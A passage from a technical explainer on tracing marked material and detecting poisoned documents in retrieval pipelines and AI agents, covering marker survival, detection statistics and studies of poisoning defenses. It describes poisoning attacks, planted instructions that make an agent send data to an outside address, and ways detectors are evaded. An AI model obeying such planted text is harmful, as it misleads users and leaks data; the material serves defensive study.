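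The detection rate stayed about the same when the threshold was tightened to allow 1% false positives, which would make a hit ten times stronger as evidence. But only 50 models were trained without the documents, so 1% amounts to half a model. Measuring the false positive rate properly at that threshold would take several hundred more such models.

An outside auditor also has no compliant copies of a commercial model for setting the threshold. Comparing the planted triggers with unreleased ones on the same model would be a partial substitute. If the planted triggers scored no higher, the auditor would have no grounds for an accusation.

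### What a hit now means

A long random string is so unlikely to appear by coincidence that the possibility can usually be ignored. A statistical marker gives a p-value instead, and the owner has to defend the assumptions behind it. Ward's assumptions include that the questions don't contain the watermark and that repeated phrases aren't counted twice. SentinelRAG's critical assumption is that a chatbot without the documents would match no more than 2% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, two matches in four questions would have a p-value of 0.05 instead of 0.002.

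The probability that the accused provider is innocent also depends on the prior odds, so a small p-value alone does not establish it. The p-value also does not measure how much the chatbot disclosed. Liu and colleagues' survey of 118 papers treats proof that a system used a collection separately from disclosure of its contents. A z of 13.9 means that the pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but an owner could reach that score by asking many questions about text that hardly any customer ever saw.

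### Correcting for many tests

A publisher that suspects one chatbot of using its documents may accept a 1% risk of a false positive. If it tests 1,000 chatbots at that level and none of them uses its documents, it should expect ten false positives. Each would look convincing by itself, but sending legal letters on that basis would be a mistake.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false accusation at 1%, the publisher would require a p-value below 0.00001 for each chatbot. The correction works even when the tests are related, for example because several chatbots use the same model, but it can't fix p-values that were wrong to begin with.

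The correction makes detection harder. For a watermark, the required z rises from 2.33 to 4.26, and because z grows with the square root of the text's length, the publisher needs about 3.4 times as much text. For SentinelRAG with four questions, two matches would no longer be enough. Three would give a p-value of 0.00003, which is still too high, so all four would have to match. It would be better to ask more questions than to require every one to match.

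The publisher has to count every test it ran. If it gave each of 200 customers a differently watermarked copy and compares one leaked text with all 200 keys, it has run 200 tests. Someone who checks the score after every answer and stops as soon as it passes the threshold has also run many tests. Fixing the number of questions in advance avoids this problem.

For agent tracing, correcting for the number of conversations searched may require a lower false-match rate than the data can confirm. Suppose 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search period. The strictest rule reported for conversations has a false-match rate of 0.2%, so it would wrongly match about 20 of them. Keeping the overall risk of any false match at 1% would require a rate of one in a million. The researchers had 180,000 unmarked conversations, and even zero matches among them would show only that the rate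 was probably below one in 60,000.

A second round would help more than a stricter threshold. The investigator could plant a new combination of properties in another exchange with the same agent and have the provider search only the accounts on the first list. If false matches in the two rounds were unrelated, about 0.04 of the 20 innocent accounts would match again. But an account that handles thousands of angry callers could match in both rounds, so the second set should use different kinds of property from the first.

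## Why can marked material pass without a hit?

A check on the Ontario pipeline's answers can detect the engineering study's marker only if the marker reaches the answer in a form the check can match. Before that, other software cleans the file, splits it into chunks and selects a few for each question, and a model writes an answer from them. Any of these steps can remove the marker while keeping the study's content.

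### Cleaning

Some cleaning removes markers by accident. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes an open-source program that cleans up text extracted from scanned pages. It deletes zero-width spaces, invisible characters that show where a line may break in languages such as Thai. Deleting them is common practice because scanning software inserts them inconsistently. This would also remove a marker built from them, without changing how the page looks.

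Security cleaning can also remove markers. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tests attacks that plant hidden instructions in web content for a retrieval pipeline to pick up. One of its defenses removes zero-width characters and look-alike letters from incoming text because attackers can use them to hide content. A company that installs this defense also removes any markers it has hidden the same way.

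Not all cleaning removes hidden characters. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), Li, Eichler and colleagues built markers from a set of 121 invisible characters. The markers survived the safety filters of chatbots such as ChatGPT and six standard procedures for cleaning training text. An owner therefore has to test a marker on the software that will handle the document.

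A visible string in the body of the text avoids most of these problems, but anyone who reads the document can see it and delete it.

### How much handling a hidden marker survives

Raz and colleagues measured these losses for four ways of hiding a marker, with 100 files for each:

- **Substituted spaces:** other space characters that look the same replace some of the ordinary spaces.
- **Invisible characters:** zero-width characters go between the letters.
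- **Look-alike letters:** Cyrillic letters replace Latin ones of the same shape, such as "a" and "o".
- **Generated text:** a language model writes a new document in which the choice of words encodes the marker.

The ways a document might be handled can be sorted into four tiers. Tier 1 is everyday handling, such as copying and pasting, re-wrapping lines and changing straight quotation marks to curly ones. Tier 2 is the standard cleaning many services apply to incoming text, which converts unusual characters to ordinary equivalents, collapses runs of spaces and removes invisible formatting characters. Tier 3 is cleaning by someone who suspects a hidden marker, and its last step is to delete every character outside ASCII, the basic set used for English. In Tier 4, a language model paraphrases the text.

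The table shows how often the decoder recovered the exact marker. For combinations, one surviving layer was enough.

| Marker | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted spaces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible characters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All three of these together | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated text | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
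| Generated text, invisible characters and look-alike letters | 99% | 99% | 97% | 0% |

Two of the three hidden-character methods failed completely under standard cleaning when used alone. The third, look-alike letters, survived, so the three together still reached 100% through Tier 2. The paper's abstract says that all methods reached 100% through Tier 2, which is true of these three as a group but not of each one.

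Generated text is the only method that lasted through Tier 3, but its marker is in the wording, so the software has to write the whole document. That works for a decoy but not for an engineering study that already exists. To mark the study, the company would have to use hidden characters, which ordinary cleaning may remove.

Raz and colleagues found that cleaning either left a file's marker intact or destroyed it, so there were no partly damaged markers that an error-correcting code could have repaired. Extra copies of the same kind of marker don't help either, because a program that deletes zero-width characters deletes all of them. Combining different kinds does help, but some combinations interfere. When the researchers added substituted spaces to the last combination in the table, recovery at Tier 3 fell from 97% to 0%. The cleaning deleted the substituted spaces, which ran neighbouring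 words together, and the decoder could no longer follow the sequence of words. The order of the cleaning steps can also decide whether a marker survives. When Tier 1 and Tier 2 cleaning came first, it turned the substituted spaces back into ordinary ones, and recovery was 96%.

### Splitting and retrieval

These tests kept each document in one piece, but a retrieval pipeline splits documents into chunks. The keyed marker takes about 72 invisible characters, which the software spreads evenly through the document. If the pipeline cut the Ontario study into ten chunks, each would hold about seven of those characters, and no single chunk could be decoded. The substituted-space marker uses roughly the first 72 spaces in the document, so it would probably fit in the first chunk and leave the other nine unmarked. Repeating the whole marker in every chunk would solve this problem, but it wouldn't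 protect the marker from cleaning.

An intact marker can produce a hit only if the search component fetches the chunk that contains it. How often it does so depends heavily on the questions. In the experiments that accompany their survey of 118 papers, Liu and colleagues had the search component return three results. It found the intended document 98.4% of the time in one experiment, but in only 40 of 96 cases in another, where a program made up its questions as it ran. A company that measures retrieval with its own test questions may therefore get a figure that doesn't apply to its employees' questions, let alone a stranger's.

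### What the answer leaves out

A model repeats a random string mainly when it copies the text around it, and how much it copies depends on the request. When Liu and colleagues asked questions designed to extract text, between 64.1% and 89.1% of answers contained a run of 20 tokens copied from a document the model was not supposed to quote. When they asked for a detailed paraphrase instead, only 3.1% of answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, contained a run of that length. CanaryRAG has a second path partly to compensate for canaries lost when a model doesn't copy the text around them.

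The paraphrases still contained much of the documents' content. Given an answer and 96 candidate documents, software picked the correct source 87.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

Content can pass without a hit because a model can convey a fact without repeating the original wording. "The valve failed at 80 degrees" and "At 80 degrees, the valve stopped working" mean the same thing. A model that receives the first sentence in its prompt can write the second, or it can answer "no" when someone asks whether the valve is safe at 90 degrees. A marker search compares characters and a filter against copying compares runs of words, so neither can match that "no", even though it reveals something about the valve.

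Liu and colleagues tested the three-question attack mentioned earlier on 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half scientific papers. For each document, people wrote three questions about facts in it and kept them hidden from the attacking program. A filter removed any run of eight tokens that matched a protected document, after converting both texts to a standard form. The program then asked its own three questions, and the researchers counted how many of the facts those hidden questions covered had come out.

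Without the filter, the program obtained a copied run of 20 tokens from 72.5% of the documents and recovered 60.0% of the hidden facts. The filter reduced copying to 0.0%, as its designers intended, but the program still recovered 48.3% of the facts (58 of 120). The filter therefore protected only about a fifth of the facts that the program would otherwise have recovered, and even that difference is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

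The 48.3% recovery rate covers only the 40 documents that the search component found. If the program learned nothing about the other 56, it recovered about 20% of the facts overall. Some of those facts may also have come from the model's training, since the program recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia articles but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers. However, the true figure could be higher, because the automatic scoring looked for exact answers. In a separate check, it registered only 51.8% of the answers that human judges said leaked some content.

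The human judges also found large differences between models. With Phi-4-14B, the filter reduced the number of answers that revealed a substantial part of the source from 12 of 18 to 7. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced them from 6 of 18 to none. The samples are small, but they suggest 48.3% is not a general rate at which facts get past such filters.

The number of questions mattered most. With the filter on, the program had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A test that stopped after one question would have made the filter look very effective. The attacker could ask only one question in 51 of the 118 papers in the survey, and could ask several and adapt them to the answers in only 11.

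The survey also sorted the 118 papers by what their main experiment measured. Only 21 measured whether protected content reached a user or whether someone could reconstruct it. The others measured things like whether the system refused forbidden questions, whether an owner could prove that a collection had been used, or whether planted falsehoods changed the answers. In all, 108 papers reported that their method improved protection, but a reader can't infer from such a result that less information got out.

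### Changes before the search

A marker that reaches the answer may have changed on the way, for example because the chatbot put part of it in bold. Normalising the text before searching undoes many such changes, but it can also erase hidden markers. When Raz and colleagues removed all punctuation and capital letters, the substituted spaces and invisible characters survived in every file, the look-alike letters in 8%, and the generated-text marker in none.

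All these losses can occur without anyone trying to hide anything. Someone who suspects that a document is marked can also remove or disguise the marker, so a recognition rate measured on ordinary text is likely to be too high for text that has been altered this way.

### A worked example

Suppose the study is in the index and the chatbot gives an answer that draws on it. For a check on the answer to produce a hit, the marker must be intact in its chunk, the pipeline must retrieve that chunk, the model must repeat the marker, and the check must recognise it. The probabilities multiply:

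sensitivity = P(intact) × P(retrieved | intact) × P(repeated | intact and retrieved) × P(recognised | repeated)

The bar means "given". The table uses invented but plausible figures and follows 1,000 marked documents, each of which contributes to one answer.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Documents remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Marker intact in its chunk | 0.9 | 900 |
| Chunk retrieved | 0.5 | 450 |
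| Marker repeated in the answer | 0.2 | 90 |
| Marker recognised | 0.99 | 89 |

The sensitivity is about 0.09, so the check misses about ten of every eleven answers that draw on a marked document. A company that tested only its search program would have measured 0.99 instead.

Each figure has to be conditional on the steps before it. If staff counted how often the marker appeared in all answers that drew on the study, including those for which the pipeline had fetched only unmarked chunks, that rate would already include the retrieval loss. Multiplying it by 0.5 would count the loss twice.

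A check on the assembled prompt doesn't depend on what the model repeats. With the same recognition rate, its sensitivity is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45

or five times as high. Marking every chunk would help as well. Any answer that drew on the study would then involve a marked chunk, which would raise the sensitivity to about 0.89 at the prompt and 0.18 at the answer. A perfect search program, by comparison, would find one more document in 1,000.

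The higher figure comes from checking the prompt, where a hit doesn't show that the answer used the passage. Staff can check the prompt to find out what the pipeline sent to the AI provider. To find out what an employee read, they also need to examine the answer, and a marker search is a poor way to do that.

Checking many answers helps only up to a point. If retrieval and repetition varied independently from one answer to the next, the chance of at least one hit in ten answers would be about 58%. Checking more answers could raise that chance to at most 90%, because there is a 10% chance that cleaning destroyed the marker when the study arrived, leaving nothing to find in any answer. Real answers are also not independent, because employees who ask similar questions tend to get the same chunks.

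### Following meaning instead of markers

A check could look for a document's influence instead of its wording, which is easily lost. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that examines an AI agent's log after a task for signs that material from an outside source affected a sensitive action, such as sending an email or writing a report.

NeuroTaint begins with a marker. It attaches a unique code to whatever the outside source returns and searches for the code in the agent's later actions. If it finds none, it looks for shared wording. It then compares meanings by turning the source and the action into embeddings **a** and **b** and computing

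similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

This is close to 1 when the two texts mean much the same thing. The usual threshold is 0.60, but it is 0.85 for material the agent retrieved from a collection or its own memory. The stricter threshold makes sense because a retrieved passage will normally be on the same topic as the answer whether or not the answer used it. NeuroTaint also compares the action with separate pieces of a long source, since one relevant paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a whole web page.

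The last test is for influence that leaves no content behind. In one example, a planted search result told an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent obeyed, but its message contained nothing from the search result. To detect such cases, NeuroTaint asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had returned something neutral. The model's answer is a prediction, so it is weaker evidence than running the agent again without the source.

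Cai and colleagues tested the program on 400 scenarios. In 200 of them, outside material was meant to influence the action. The table groups those 200 by the main evidence needed to detect the influence.

| Main evidence | Scenarios | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Similar meaning in one part of a long source | 15 | 15 |
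| Effect on the agent's decision | 40 | 37 |

The marker was the main evidence in only 15 of the 200 scenarios, while 140 depended on meaning or on the agent's decision. The researchers chose this mix, so it can't be used to estimate how often markers fail in practice, but it does show that a program can detect many cases in which a marker search would have nothing to find.

They also expect the attached code to survive most summaries because it comes at the end of the text. That seems optimistic, since software that shortens a document by cutting off the end would remove the code first.

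Tracking meaning produces weaker evidence than a marker does. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 scenarios in which the source influenced the action, but it also flagged 16 of the 200 without any influence, mostly because the action was on the same topic as the source or used facts the model already knew. Given equal numbers of each, a flagged scenario was therefore about 12 times as likely to involve influence as not. The exact marker caused no false alarms. Using both makes sense, because a marker that survives is strong evidence, and comparing meanings gives people leads to review when the marker is lost.

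The detection rate also depends on which model runs the agent. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint flagged only 54.7% of the scenarios meant to involve influence. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger model stopping some attacks before the sensitive action. The labels describe what each scenario was designed to produce, so an attack the model stopped still counts as a miss.

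### Routes nobody checks

Even a perfect check finds nothing on a route it doesn't cover. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) examined this problem in *AgentLeak*, which looks at systems where one AI agent divides a task among others. In one healthcare workflow, the scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation containing no private data, but its earlier message to another agent had included the patient's complete medical record.

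The main test used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. The researchers recorded whether private details the task didn't require appeared in the final output, in messages between agents or in the agents' shared memory.

| Where private details appeared | Share of multi-agent runs |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
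| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that something leaked in 68.9% of multi-agent runs, but only 27.2% of runs leaked in the final output. Checking only the output therefore missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. They conclude that it misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between the two percentages, so it is a share of all runs. A single agent leaked more often in its final output, in 43.2% of runs, so a company that checked only the output might think that dividing the work among agents had made the system safer.

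Their strict definition of a leak includes an unnecessary detail passed between two agents in the same company's system, even if no outsider ever sees it. In the Ontario pipeline, a message from the main agent to a subordinate agent would matter mainly if it went to another provider or stayed in a log that more people could read.

The researchers also compared detection methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of text. A search for planted markers produced no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks. Adding a search for standard formats, such as social security numbers, raised this to 18%, while a language model that judged meaning found 92.6% by itself. Many of the private details were ordinary facts that had never carried a marker, so the 8% doesn't measure how often markers survive. But for a company that has marked only some of its documents, 8% may be closer to the share of leaks a marker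 search would find than the rate at which the search recognises intact markers.

In these tests, moving the check from final outputs to messages between agents would have helped more than improving it. A perfect check on the messages would have caught nearly every run with a leak, while a perfect check on final outputs would have caught about two in five. The main test did not measure tool calls, system logs or saved files, so the 68.9% could be too low.

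## What follows when no marker is found?

Finding no marker can be evidence that a company's marked documents stayed where they belong, if the search would probably have detected any that hadn't. Because most documents, hostile or benign, never had a marker, finding none is seldom evidence that a newly arrived document is safe to add to the collection, though people tend to treat it that way.

### Did marked material cross?

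Bayes' theorem applies to silence as well as to hits:

odds of a crossing after no hit = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − P(hit | no crossing))

With a long random marker, the fraction's denominator is close to 1, so its value depends almost entirely on the sensitivity. In the worked example, the check on the chatbot's answers had a sensitivity of 0.09. If staff thought there was a 10% chance that a given answer drew on the engineering study, finding no marker would lower that only to 9.2%. With a marker in every chunk and a check on the assembled prompt, the sensitivity was 0.89, and finding no marker would lower the 10% to 1.2%.

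Many silent checks are worth more than one. Suppose staff send the chatbot 300 probes, meaning questions of the kind employees ask, and search every answer. If each probe has the same chance h of producing a hit, and the probes are independent, the chance that all 300 stay silent is

(1 − h)³⁰⁰

If the true hit rate, h, were above 1%, 300 probes in a row would find no marker less than 5% of the time, so staff can be 95% confident that h is no more than 1%. For n probes that all find no marker, the 95% upper bound on h is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

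The bound is on hits, but staff want to know how often answers draw on marked documents. Only 9% of such answers produce a hit, so

rate of such answers ≤ (3/n) / sensitivity = 0.01 / 0.09 ≈ 11%

One answer in nine could therefore draw on a marked document even if none of the 300 answers contains a marker. The table shows the same calculation for the other sensitivities in the worked example.

| Where staff check | Sensitivity | Bound after 300 silent probes | Silent probes needed for a 1% bound |
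|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, one chunk marked | 0.09 | 11% | 3,300 |
| Answer, every chunk marked | 0.18 | 5.6% | 1,700 |
| Prompt, one chunk marked | 0.45 | 2.2% | 670 |
| Prompt, every chunk marked | 0.89 | 1.1% | 340 |

All these figures assume independent probes. If staff wrote 30 questions and rephrased each one ten ways, and the rephrasings all retrieved the same chunks, they would have only 30 independent observations. The bound on hits would be about 10%, and dividing that by 0.09 gives more than 100%, so the test would have ruled out nothing. The test also rules out nothing if cleaning destroyed the marker.

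The sensitivity is an estimate too. If staff ran 100 positive controls and nine produced hits, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 5%, which would raise the 11% to about 20%. Staff also have to run the controls alongside the probes, because a check that broke the day before would also return no hits on any of the 300 probes. The probes have to resemble the questions that matter.

The bound doesn't cover untested routes. Sensitivity on those routes is zero, and dividing by zero gives no upper limit, so sending 3,000 probes instead of 300 doesn't help.

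The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) studied a pipeline that answers from text chunks and from a graph, an automatically built map of the things the documents mention and how they relate. The experiment included 360 planted false documents, which could serve as marked material because they were known. A filter withheld chunks from any document not on a register. In one run with the filter on, none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from the planted documents. The rule of three would put the leakage rate below about 0.1% if the chunks were independent, or below about 4% if each of the 72 questions counts as one observation.

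Even so, the chatbot gave some of the attacker's answers in other runs with the same filter. He's thesis examined the complete prompt three times for each of two of those questions. The false claim appeared all six times, always in the graph's descriptions and never in the chunks. The count of zero chunks was accurate, but no check covered the descriptions.

### Is the document benign?

Now suppose a document arrives from outside, and software compares it with the company's register and finds no marker. Bayes' theorem gives

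odds of hostile after no marker = odds before × P(no marker | hostile) / P(no marker | benign)

If hostile and benign documents are equally likely to lack a marker, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. This is usually true of outside documents, even with a perfect search program, because neither an attacker nor a supplier writing an honest manual has any reason to include a string from the company's private register.

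In a collection that includes the company's own files, an unmarked document can be slightly more likely to be hostile than one picked at random. If the company marks 10% of its benign documents and attackers' documents never carry a marker, the absence of a marker multiplies the odds that a document is hostile by 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

Finding no marker is mildly reassuring only if some hostile documents carry markers, which can happen when a company tests its own defenses. Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hostile. Security staff wrote 20 of those as tests and marked them, and attackers wrote the other 80. A search finds 19 of the marked documents, and staff remove them.

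| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 10,000 | 9,981 |
| Hostile documents | 100 | 81 |
| Marked test plants | 20 | 1 |
| Unmarked hostile documents | 80 | 80 |
| Share that is hostile | 1.00% | 0.81% |

The search found 95% of the marked documents that the company had planted, and a report to management could easily misstate that figure as the share of all hostile documents caught. The true share is 19%, and the search caught none of the documents that attackers wrote. The hostile share of the collection fell from 1.00% to 0.81% only because the company removed documents it had planted. Excluding the plants, 80 of 9,980 documents were hostile both before and after the search.

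The planted documents serve as positive controls. Staff can also use them to test a detector that uses content and ignores the marker, because they know which documents it should flag.

### Poisoned documents

The 80 unmarked documents might resemble those in the best-known early study of the problem. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, chose questions, picked a wrong answer to each, and wrote texts meant to make a retrieval pipeline give that answer. Each text had to rank high enough for the pipeline to fetch it and then persuade the model, so they built it from two parts:

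planted text = S + I

I is a short passage that GPT-4 writes to support the wrong answer. In one example, it was a report that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. S makes the text look relevant to the question. In the simpler version of the attack, S is the question itself, because no other text resembles the question more closely.

On Natural Questions, a set of search questions with a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, planting the question and the passage together produced the wrong answer 97% of the time, with five planted texts per question. Planting the passage alone produced it 69% of the time, and planting the question alone 3%. Neither paraphrasing nor a filter for improbable-looking text was a sufficient defense.

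Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not read the collection and so could not have copied a marker from it. A search for the owner's markers would find none in the texts the attacker planted, just as it would find none in an unmarked Wikipedia article.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested an even plainer attack by planting false statements in an AI agent's memory, the store of notes it keeps from earlier conversations. For example, one planted note gave a user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 when it was 20. The planted notes made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%.

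The system screened everything before storing it. In a separate test, the screening had caught 83% of hidden instructions while flagging only 1.5% of harmless text full of suspicious-sounding words. It refused none of the 360 false notes, however. There were three notes for each of 120 questions. Even if the screening always accepts or refuses all three together, the rule of three puts its catch rate for false notes like these below 2.5%, with 95% confidence.

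Karunanidhi argues that no detector could do much better from the text alone. A detector can look for wording that resembles an instruction to the model, but a false number reads the same as a true one. To catch the note about playlists, the screening program would need access to the user's actual playlist count, and if that were available, the agent would hardly need the memory.

### Detectors that use other signals

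Many attacks leave traces, and detectors published in 2026 look for them in the wording of documents, in the agreement between documents and in the model's internal behaviour. A document that passes such a test is less likely to be poisoned if poisoned documents pass less often than clean ones. The size of the reduction depends on how often the test misses poisoned documents and how often it flags clean ones.

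PoisonedRAG's five texts all promote the same answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a detector that relies on this repetition. TRACE estimates how strongly each word in the retrieved documents affects the model's tendency to begin its response with "Yes, the answer is:". In the balanced setting, it flags a word or phrase that has a strong influence in at least four of the five documents. It then estimates which words lead the model to produce the flagged phrase, and raises an alert if the same influential words recur in at least three documents.

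TRACE raised an alert for 88.1% of poisoned sets and 13.2% of clean ones. If 1% of the sets a pipeline retrieves were poisoned, TRACE would give about 88 correct alerts and 1,303 false ones over 10,000 questions, so only about 6% of its alerts would be right. The lack of an alert would be more reliable, since only 12 of the roughly 8,600 sets that passed would be poisoned (0.14%).

That reassurance applies only to coordinated attacks, because a single planted document doesn't create the repetition that TRACE detects. Clean documents sometimes do create it. In 17 sets where at least three clean documents supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39.2%. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE for initial screening but acknowledge that it can't determine whether the agreement it finds is true, false, benign or malicious.

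**Concentrated attention.** A language model gives each part of its input a weight, called attention, as it writes. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that attention spreads fairly evenly over honest documents but concentrates on planted ones. Their detector, D-SCAN, measures this partly by entropy:

H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

Here wₖ is document k's share of the attention, adjusted for length. If five documents get equal shares, H is 1.61. If one gets 80% and the others 5% each, H falls to 0.78. A simple classifier combines H with related measures. Given one poisoned case and one clean one, it scored the poisoned case as more suspicious 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the test set. Ren and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate at a working threshold, so nobody can calculate from their results how much a pass should reduce suspicion.

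**Combined scores.** Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combine three measures into a trust score:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F is how well the documents support the answer, C is how well they agree with one another, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning, based on signs such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The system reduces the score further when P is very high. With 15 poisoned cases of each kind, it caught all of the inserted instructions, eight of the contradictions, three of the subtle changes and none of the swapped names or numbers.

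For zero swaps caught out of 15, the paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 20.4%, close to the 20% from the rule of three. The detector might therefore catch a few swaps in a larger test, but there is no evidence that it catches any. In a test that mixed the four kinds, it caught 40% of the poisoned cases. Its accuracy was 91%, compared with the 85% it would have scored by calling every case clean.

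A classifier in *RAGuard* (2026) judges each document by its text alone, without using its neighbours or the model. On Natural Questions, about 85% of the documents it flagged were poisoned, but it caught only 23% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned documents it missed were rewrites whose wording was too close to the originals for the classifier to tell them apart.

Results like these also depend on how the researchers wrote the poisoned texts. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do, and a detector can do well on such texts just by detecting the question's wording. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the threshold they used.

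To see how much this matters, they rebuilt a filter by Cheng and colleagues, also called RAGuard but unrelated to the classifier above. They deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's texts and changed nothing else. The pipeline still retrieved 93% of the texts, but the filter's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. In D-SCAN's test data, word count alone separated the longer planted documents from the clean ones almost perfectly, so the test can't rule out that D-SCAN relies on length.

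The next table shows how passing each check changes an initial 1% chance of poisoning. TRACE and the trust score apply to everything retrieved for one question, while the other checks apply to single documents. The false-alarm rate for *RAGuard* follows from its other results, because the test had equal numbers of clean and poisoned documents.

| Check | Poison tested | Missed | False alarms | Chance of poisoning after a pass |
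|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker search | Any without a marker | 100% | 0% | 1.00% |
| TRACE | Five texts pushing one answer | 11.9% | 13.2% | 0.14% |
| Giri and colleagues | Four kinds mixed | 60% | 0% | 0.60% |
| Giri and colleagues | Swapped names and numbers | 100% | 0% | 1.00% |
| *RAGuard* | Subtle rewrites | 77% | 4% | 0.81% |
| Cheng and colleagues' filter | Question included | 19.1% | 6.5% | 0.21% |
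| Cheng and colleagues' filter | Question deleted | 76.3% | 6.1% | 0.81% |

Deleting one sentence from the planted text removed most of the reassurance that passing the filter had given. An attacker can delete that sentence as easily as a researcher can, so the last row is the safer guide.

Kumar and Sahaym let an automated attacker submit each document to their own detector up to 500 times, changing words between attempts and learning only whether the document passed. The attacker got 97.7% of its documents past the detector. When an attacker has that kind of access, a pass means almost as little as a missing marker.

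### When every approved document must carry a signature

Some systems are designed so that a missing marker is informative. If a company requires every approved document to carry a valid digital signature, and the pipeline checks for it, approved documents will rarely lack one and unapproved documents almost always will. The fraction in Bayes' theorem is then far from 1.

Suppose people submit 10,000 documents to such a system, 9,800 with approval and 200 without. Nobody can forge a signature, so all 200 unapproved documents fail the check. File conversion breaks the signature on 1% of the approved documents, so another 98 fail. Of the 298 documents that fail, 200, or 67%, lack approval, compared with 2% of all submissions, so a missing signature is strong evidence of missing approval.

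A missing marker is much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose 190 of the 200 unapproved documents are drafts, late amendments and suppliers' manuals, and the other ten are hostile. Then about 3% of the documents that fail the check are hostile. That is 34 times the rate among all submissions, so the rule is worth having, but treating every failure as an attack would be wrong about 97% of the time.

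Requiring signed entries does stop outsiders. In *SMSR* (2026), a study of signed memory for AI agents, it cut the success rate of unsigned attacks from 93–100% to zero. One of those attacks used fluent text in the style of company policy and had beaten a content filter every time. Attackers who could sign their entries still succeeded 37.8% of the time, even against a second layer of defense. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains that a signature shows that an authorised component wrote an entry, but that component may be a plugin that an attacker has taken over.

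In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested signed bundles of new documents on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, which answered questions offline. Checking the signature and file contents blocked bundles from unknown signers and bundles with altered passages, but let through six of nine kinds of bad update, including expired bundles and old ones presented as new. Adding checks on version, expiry date, withdrawn keys and compatibility blocked all nine.

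Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then added 150 false passages to a collection of 950 and signed the result with the proper key. Every check on the bundle passed. Of 30 questions that the system had previously answered correctly, it now gave the attacker's answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. A further test of whether the retrieved passages supported the answer rejected none of the 14, because the false passages supported the false answers well. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that somebody has to vet the contents before signing.

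Vetting has to cover the whole file. *False RAG Entry Injection*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue of attack techniques, describes hiding a false document inside an ordinary one so that the model treats the hidden text as a separate search result. The attacker may also be able to invent the false document's title, author and date. An approver who skims the outer document and signs the file also signs the hidden one.

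A missing signature is informative only if nearly every benign document was signed to begin with. Most pages on the open web were never signed, so the fraction in Bayes' theorem goes back to about 1. Signatures also disappear in ordinary use. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) notes that signed records of a file's origin don't survive operations that strip or replace them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of taking a screenshot of an image, and treats a missing record as leaving the origin unresolved.

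Even in a closed system, the benign documents that fail the check may be the ones people need most. The filter in He's thesis used a register of approved files instead of signatures, and it could not distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment to the building rules. An architect asking about a rule that changed last week needs the filter to accept that amendment.

A gentler policy is to rank unapproved material lower instead of excluding it. Karunanidhi tested this with a score that added a note's similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of the channel it came through. At the original setting, trust could outweigh a similarity difference of at most 0.175, but planted notes gained about 0.32 by imitating the question, so the defense had no measurable effect. A higher setting raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% where most of the untrusted notes were harmless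 and the useful notes came through trusted channels. But when the notes containing the right answers came through an untrusted channel, the same setting pushed all of them out of the results for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

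## Does quarantining a document show that what it says is false?

Quarantining a document does not show that what it says is false. Staff or software quarantine a document under a rule, so quarantine shows that the document met the rule's conditions, or at least that the software judged that it did. Whether this bears on the truth of the document's statements depends on what the rule checks. The usual rules check other things, such as who may use the document, where it came from and how a language model might react to it.

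### Five rules

| Rule | What the software checks | An accurate document it would hold back |
|---|---|---|
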